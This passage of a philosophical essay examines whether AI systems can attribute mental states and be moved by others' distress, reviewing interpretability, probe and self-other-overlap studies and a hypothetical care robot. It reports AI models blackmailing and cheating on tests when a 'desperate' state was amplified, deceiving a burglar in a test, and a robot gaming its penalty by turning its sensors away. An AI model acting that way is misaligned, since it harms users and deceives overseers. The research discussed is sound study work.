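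The researchers tested this by copying internal states from one story into another. In Llama-3-70B, they replaced the state that should point to the *second* drink with one that should point to the *first*. As predicted, the model then answered "beer", the first drink in the story receiving the copied state. Beer was not the correct answer to either story, and the other story was about different drinks, so the swap had changed which drink the model retrieved rather than just copying an answer across. When a story said that one character could see the other, the model used another mark to add what the observer had seen to what it had stored about her.

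This is better evidence than a test score because it shows how the model reaches its answer. But the researchers used only stories that the models had answered correctly, so the results explain the successes without showing how common they are. The model also stores a quite simple link between a person, an object and a condition, much as an infant with Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind would link a person to an object and a place. A sceptic could say the model has only recorded who dealt with which container.

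*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares the motives that people and language models attribute to a doctor in a story, who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for treatments the colleague never gave. People attribute to the doctor a sense of duty and concern for others, but also some wish to harm the colleague or benefit himself. Language models attribute better motives to him than people do.

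Wu and Shi wanted to know whether a model, Gemma 4 12B, privately represents the worse motives and leaves them out of its answers. They trained *probes*, simple programs that look for a motive in a model's internal activity, on short texts that stated why someone acted. Then they compared the probes' readings with the model's own ratings, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported his colleague within the clinic, the results were:

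| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model's ratings and the probe's readings for bad motives were both low, so the ratings didn't seem to conceal any. But the model attributed much more concern for others to the doctor than the probe detected. In a similar story about an insurance employee, the model mentioned a wish to harm in at most 1% of its free answers, compared with 8.5–16.3% of people's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to 55–93%.

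So the model can use evidence about motives, but its statements about them don't always reflect what it has inferred. Its praise for the doctor may partly come from a habit of speaking well of people who report fraud. Each probe also tests for a motive in only one form, so it may miss concern for others that the model represents in another form.

### The sceptical and the favourable reading

On the sceptical reading, language models match behaviour on a very large scale. They have learned how people write about characters who are mistaken, and they can keep track of names, objects and events, which is enough for simple stories. This would explain why they answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will report it. Someone who really attributed ignorance to her would be unlikely to make that mistake so often. As with the gaming problem, training on human writing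 is enough to explain the impressive answers.

The case that machines infer mental states starts from experiments on the models' internal workings. If a model keeps a record of what Carla has seen, separate from what is really there, and its answers about her beliefs depend on that record, it is doing much of what a mindreader does. It learned to do this in training, as people do in childhood. A model that fails to take someone's belief into account may still be able to attribute that belief. Many five-year-olds pass the false-belief test but still blame Grace for the accidental poisoning, and nobody concludes that they can't mindread.

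For simple beliefs, the better interpretation is that the models infer mental states. A sceptic can redescribe Carla's belief as a record of what was in front of her, but the model uses that record to answer a question about what she *believes*, and its answer changes when the record changes. This is a limited kind of mindreading, and the models that Gu and Saxena tested applied it unreliably.

Nichols's concern mechanism, however, requires the thought that someone is in distress, not an understanding of their beliefs. A model could track perfectly who has seen which cup without representing anyone as suffering. A more direct test would use stories in which a character smiles despite being in pain, or sobs while acting in a play. Researchers could look for an internal state that tracks the character's distress rather than her outward expression, and check whether altering it changes the model's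 answers about what she needs.

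## Whether a machine could be moved by what it detects

If researchers found a state inside a machine that tracks distress, they would have shown that the machine represents distress. But a pickpocket can represent a victim's distress without being moved by it. Suppose a care-home robot's camera and microphone pick up a resident, Mr Bell, sitting on the edge of his bed at night, groaning and holding his side. A program classifies this as distress, and the robot goes to him, speaks in a low voice and calls the nurse. This is useful, but it leaves open whether Mr Bell's distress *moves* the robot in any way.

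### Monsó's conditions at the bedside

Monsó's minimal moral empathy requires a creature to detect distress behaviour, to reliably feel an emotion about it as a result, and to feel an urge to respond in a friendly way.

The robot can probably meet the first condition. It will make mistakes, but Monsó allows a creature to miss some distress. It also doesn't need a concept of pain, so doubts about whether machines can mindread don't count against it here.

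The emotion is harder. When the program classifies the groan, a number in the robot's memory rises, say from 0.1 to 0.8, but calling that number "distress" doesn't make it an emotion. When Higgins is upset, his attention goes to Jane, he gives up his nap, his body changes, and he takes a while to settle. Engineers could give the number similar effects by letting it interrupt other tasks and fade slowly. The emotion in Monsó's account also comes from contagion, so it should resemble the other individual's emotion. The robot would need a state that occurs when things go badly for it, such as when its motor overheats, and Mr Bell's groan would have to trigger that same state. Engineers could build this too, but people would still disagree about whether the result was an emotion or only a model of one.

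The emotion must also be about Mr Bell's groaning. The robot could store a link between its state and Mr Bell, look for him when he leaves the room, and stay in that state until he is better. But if engineers train it with a penalty whenever the number is high, it can lower the number either by comforting Mr Bell or by pointing its camera and microphone at the wall. Pointing them at the wall is like leaving the room to get away from bad music. Engineers could run a version of Batson's escape experiment by giving the robot an easy way to stop detecting distress and seeing whether it still helps. If it turned away, it would have learned only to keep the number down. If it kept helping, that would be better evidence that its state was about Mr Bell's groaning, unless the engineers had penalised it for turning away.

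Finally, the emotion has to produce the response. If a rule makes the robot call the nurse when it hears groans, and the number controls only its facial expression, the robot would help just as well without the number. A signal would merely trigger its help, as it does the ant's. Engineers can check this more easily in a robot than in a dog, by holding the number at zero while Mr Bell groans and seeing whether the robot still goes to him.

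### The same obstacle on the other views

The other accounts start from something different but reach a similar difficulty:

| View | What the robot must detect or understand | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Monsó | Mr Bell's distress behaviour | An emotion about it, with an urge to comfort him |
| Nichols | That he is in distress | An emotional response that motivates help |
| Sober and Wilson | That his situation is bad | Being moved by it |
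| Cova | That he has interests | Valuing those interests for their own sake |

On Nichols's account, the robot must attribute distress to Mr Bell, and an emotion should follow. A robot that runs on a language model may come close to making the attribution. But the simplest way to build a helpful robot leaves out the emotion, because the attribution can directly raise the priority of helping. Nichols doubts that people take this direct route, but his evidence is about human motivation, so it doesn't show that a machine built this way would lack concern. His account also gives no reason to think that the machine would have any.

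Sympathy with a person's situation doesn't require the robot to detect distress. If Mr Bell is asleep and his oxygen tube has slipped, the robot could work out that this is bad for him. But Sober and Wilson's sympathiser is *moved* by the other's situation, which takes more than responding to it. A smoke alarm responds to a situation that is bad for a sleeper, and nobody thinks it feels sorry for him.

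These three views disagree about how much a caring creature must understand about minds. A machine might understand enough to satisfy any of them and still lack the required emotion. Cova's account may avoid this problem because it does not require any particular emotion. If a robot could value Mr Bell's interests without feeling anything, it might care about him in Cova's sense.

### Moral zombies and the organic view

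The philosopher Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that this is possible. In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends just as people do, but never feels guilt or pleasure. She argues that neither it nor an algorithm could be a moral agent:

1. A being acts for a moral reason only if the reason matters to it, which requires it to value something.
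2. A being that can't feel can't value anything. It must at least be able to feel pleasure and pain.
3. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
4. They therefore can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's aching arms would give a human helper a reason to act, but the robot is only following an instruction. It has no desire to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz does not require the helper to have felt the same pain. A person who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour because they have felt other kinds of pain.

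Véliz's argument is about responsibility, which Higgins lacks. But its second step also applies to moral subjects, since a being that values nothing can't have a moral motive, whether or not it is responsible. Dogs have feelings, so this step does not exclude Higgins.

Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008) presents the *organic view*, which holds that computational systems, however intelligent, are unlikely to be sentient and so can't have the "empathic rationality" that a moral agent needs. Tollon's *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019) explains the term with a machine that Torrance imagines. The machine recognises that others have feelings and works out how each possible action would affect them, but feels nothing itself. On the organic view, it lacks empathic rationality because it can't identify with experiences of a kind it never has. The view also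 holds that organisms maintain themselves and have a stake in surviving, whereas a machine's makers maintain it and care what happens to it. This leaves room for artificial life that really maintained itself, and Torrance accepts that the whole view may be wrong.

Tollon objects that we can't observe inner feelings even in other people, and proposes defining moral agency by what a system does. The proposal resembles Danaher's argument about moral status and has the same weakness, because it sets aside what we know about how Mr Bell and the robot are made.

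### Moral agency without feeling

Semler (2025) gives a more detailed reply in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised. Semler argues that a moral agent must act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and that none of these requires consciousness. Two parts of the argument are relevant to the care robot.

On a popular account, a desire is whatever state combines with beliefs to produce action, and it need not come with any feeling. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, but wanting it doesn't feel like anything. Semler thinks the same may be true of Thea's broader wish to share what she knows. A robot could therefore want Mr Bell to be comfortable if it had a state that played this role.

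Semler also argues that people can grasp the moral importance of an experience they haven't had. Someone who has never lost anyone can have the concept of grief, and a man can understand why women's experiences at work matter morally. Véliz could answer that everyone in these examples has felt *something*, which is all she requires. Semler acknowledges that non-conscious moral agency is hard to picture, because the usual borderline cases, such as children and people with psychopathy, are all conscious.

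Semler also argues that if only feelings could motivate moral action, psychological egoism would be true, and most philosophers reject it. But egoism doesn't follow, because a feeling can move someone to act without being what they are trying to get. Batson's helpers may have been aiming at the other woman's welfare and not at feeling better, but he thinks a feeling, empathic concern, gave them this aim. Semler needs a separate argument that something unfelt could also motivate moral action. The account of desire supplies one for action in general, but it is less clear that it covers caring.

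Véliz's first reply to people who think that acting like a moral agent is enough is that a program follows substitutes for moral reasons. A robot told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and if programmers added an exception for vaccines, it would fail in some other case. This is a good objection to relying on a list of rules. But Higgins also responds to crying and would presumably be upset at the clinic too, so if following an imperfect sign ruled out moral motives, it would rule out his.

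Her second reply, which she thinks is more important, is that the people who build and use algorithms will escape blame if we treat the algorithms as responsible. This is a strong reason not to blame the robot when it gives Mr Bell the wrong pills, but it isn't evidence about what moves the robot. Rowlands's category of moral subjects also removes much of this worry, since a moral subject need not be responsible for anything.

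Semler doesn't think current systems are moral agents, because they have no mental states and very little moral competence. Semler also accepts that a moral agent without consciousness would have no emotional contagion, no pleasure in doing right and no pain at injustice. Such an agent would therefore fail Monsó's conditions for minimal moral empathy. This means that minimal moral empathy and moral agency could each exist without the other, the first in a dog and the second in an unfeeling robot.

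The dispute depends partly on what caring is. If caring about Mr Bell means having his welfare as a goal for its own sake, then Semler's arguments make it plausible that an unfeeling robot could care. But people usually mean more. If a relative learned that the robot would work all night to relieve Mr Bell's pain but had never been bothered by that pain, the relative might reasonably say that the robot looked after him without caring about him.

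### Emotion representations in a language model

In April 2026, interpretability researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models, has internal representations of emotions that affect its behavior. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of activity for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other settings, such as when a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller. The pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became dangerous.

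The researchers then altered the patterns directly. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not honestly complete. The care robot's number would have to pass this kind of test, because passing it shows that the state helps to cause the behaviour.

They call these states *functional emotions* and say that their results don't show whether the model feels anything. They also don't claim to have found a lasting mood. The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, which may be a fictional character's. As with the gaming problem, the model probably learned these patterns from human writing, because representing a person's anger makes it easier to predict what that person will write.

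The findings make it harder to say that language models only produce emotional *words*. But the most striking results concern desperation, which needn't be about anyone else. For Monsó's purposes, researchers would need to find a state that is triggered by another person's distress, is directed at that person, and makes the model more likely to help even when it could easily change the subject.

### Machines and psychopathy

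If machines come to understand people's feelings but remain unmoved by them, they may seem to resemble people with psychopathy. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) write in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that "All machines by default are psychopaths". They give this as a reason to give machines empathy, but offer little argument for the claim itself.

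In *Science Robotics* in 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and his colleagues warned that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and displaying suitable responses, and had neglected affect. In their view, this encourages "sociopathic" behaviour, because a machine could learn to predict what hurts people without having any reason to avoid hurting them. They proposed building machines that are themselves vulnerable. Such a machine would have something like a body to maintain, and harm to others would affect it somewhat as harm to itself does.

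Like a person with psychopathy, a robot could use its knowledge of Mr Bell to talk him out of his savings as easily as to comfort him. But people with psychopathy are dangerous in large part because they also want things for themselves, such as money or excitement. A machine can lack empathy without having such desires, as a lift does. The comparison applies better to systems that pursue their own goals, or a company's, and can reach them more easily by manipulating someone.

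Clinical evidence also complicates the comparison between people with psychopathy and machines without affect. Some offenders with psychopathy seem able to share others' feelings when researchers ask them to, which such a machine could not do. Semler adds that people with psychopathy may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they aren't moral agents, the reason may be their poor self-control rather than their lack of shared feeling.

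### Planning from Alice's point of view

Researchers who try to build concern often begin with understanding. In *Towards Empathetic Planning*, Shvo and McIlraith (2019) designed a virtual assistant that plans with another person's beliefs in mind. Their example is Alice, who has panic disorder and avoids crowded buses. She walks to work because she believes every bus on the route is crowded. The "empathetic" assistant knows of a nearly empty bus, so it tells her about it and suggests taking it. The "sympathetic" assistant assumes Alice sees the world as it does and recommends a crowded bus.

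Shvo and McIlraith showed 40 people twelve written scenarios and asked whether the assistant had successfully taken Alice's perspective. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.21 for the empathetic assistant and 1.72 for the sympathetic one. In 82% of responses to the scenarios with the empathetic assistant, participants agreed that it would be helpful.

The labels "empathetic" and "sympathetic" are misleading here, because neither assistant has emotions, and the sympathetic one isn't sorry for Alice. It makes the mistake Nichols calls mindreading egocentrism, like a toddler who offers an adult his teddy bear. The empathetic assistant didn't have to work out what Alice believed or feared, because the researchers had encoded this in advance. The study therefore shows that people notice when advice takes account of someone's beliefs and fears. It doesn't test whether anything moves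 the assistant to help, since the researchers gave both versions Alice's goal. They warn that similar methods could be used to manipulate people.

### Treating others like oneself

In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and his colleagues trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing matching sentences about themselves and about someone else, a similarity they called *self-other overlap*. In the main test, a would-be burglar asks which room to go to, and the model can deceive him by naming the room with the less valuable object. After training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest of three models, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in the other two.

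These are large effects, but they concern honesty, and telling a burglar where the valuables are is not clearly a case of concern for others. The idea also resembles Cialdini's oneness and has a similar difficulty. To look after Mr Bell, the robot needs to remember which of them is ill and how their needs differ. If it treated him exactly as it treats itself, it would offer him a charging socket. Carauleanu's group wanted to reduce the distinction between self and other only where it supports deception, but it is hard to predict which other uses of the distinction will suffer.

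Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, take inspiration from this work but criticise it as based mainly on intuition, and point out that it depends on correctly finding the model's representations of itself and others. Their own system starts with the more basic problem of discovering which things in its surroundings are agents. As they put it, one would need to know a great deal to decide whether an apple *wanted* to fall off the table.

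The system looks for movements it can predict by treating them as the choices of something like itself. Kuhn and colleagues first trained one program to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. The new system started from that program's settings and observed a different program, which had learned to reach one edge of the grid, alongside a decoy that moved at random. The system wasn't told which of the two was the agent or what its goal was, but it learned to imitate the one with a goal. Over five runs, it did far better than random movement and nearly as well as the program it was copying.

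Kuhn and colleagues hope that such a system could later combine its own goals with those of the agents it finds, and would then tend to care for them. They have not built this part, and describe the present task as purely finding things out. The missing part is the harder one for moral concern. A predator would also benefit from telling prey from blowing leaves and knowing where the prey was heading. The method might also overlook those who most need care, since a patient who can't move gives it no movements to explain.

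### A number for concern

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that, unlike the others, separates predicting what a partner will do from giving weight to how things turn out for the partner. Pairs of simulated agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

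Each agent judges its options roughly by this formula, where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1:

(1 − *λ*) × own expected payoff + *λ* × partner's expected payoff

An agent with *λ* = 0 is entirely selfish, and one with *λ* = 0.5 gives both payoffs equal weight. For a single round, the formula gives these values:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent (*λ* = 0) cooperates | 3 | 0 |
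| Selfish agent defects | 5 | 1 |
| Equal-weight agent (*λ* = 0.5) cooperates | 3 | 2.5 |
| Equal-weight agent defects | 2.5 | 1 |

In a single round, the selfish agent does better by defecting no matter what its partner does, so predicting the partner accurately won't make it cooperate. In the repeated game too, Albarracin and colleagues found that better prediction didn't produce cooperation when *λ* was 0. When both agents gave enough weight to each other's payoffs, they kept cooperating.

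The equal-weight agent does better by cooperating even with a partner that defects, because it counts the partner's 5 points as partly a gain. This makes it easy to exploit. Albarracin and colleagues found that when agents differed greatly in their concern for each other, the less concerned one systematically took advantage of the other. Concern for others therefore needs some protection against people who abuse it. In a care home, for example, a dishonest visitor could take advantage of a robot that gave equal weight to everyone's wishes.

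This clearly shows that mindreading and concern can be separated in a machine, as Nichols and others think they can be in people. But the researchers chose *λ* themselves, and their agents neither catch nor share emotions. Véliz thinks an unfeeling machine's values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and *λ* fits that description almost exactly. A defender of a functional account could answer that *λ* makes the partner's gain one of the agent's own ends. That may be enough for a very thin version of Cova's valuing, but it isn't enough for Monsó, because the agents have no emotion for *λ* to strengthen.

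### Whether to build empathy in

Some critics of empathy would not want a machine to have it. Paul Bloom, one of the sceptics Persson and Savulescu replied to, argues that empathy makes people favour whoever is nearby, attractive or similar to them. In a 1995 experiment, Batson and his colleagues told participants about Sheri, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for treatment. About three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings chose to move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

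A care robot with minimal moral empathy would go to whoever groaned loudest, while a resident who didn't like to make a fuss lay awake in pain. Sympathy with people's situations would work better, and so might a rule that the robot must check on everyone. But someone would have to notice when the rule was failing. Persson and Savulescu point out that people can deliberately imagine the suffering of those they overlook. This suggests that a being can correct the bias in its own concern, at least if it can reflect on that concern.

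The proposal to make machines vulnerable raises another problem. If a robot's distress were only functional, Véliz would deny that the robot cared. If the robot really felt distress, its makers would have created a new moral patient and given it a job that regularly made it suffer. They would also have given it a reason to protect itself, which could conflict with looking after Mr Bell. The home might still prefer a robot that feels nothing and reliably calls the nurse.
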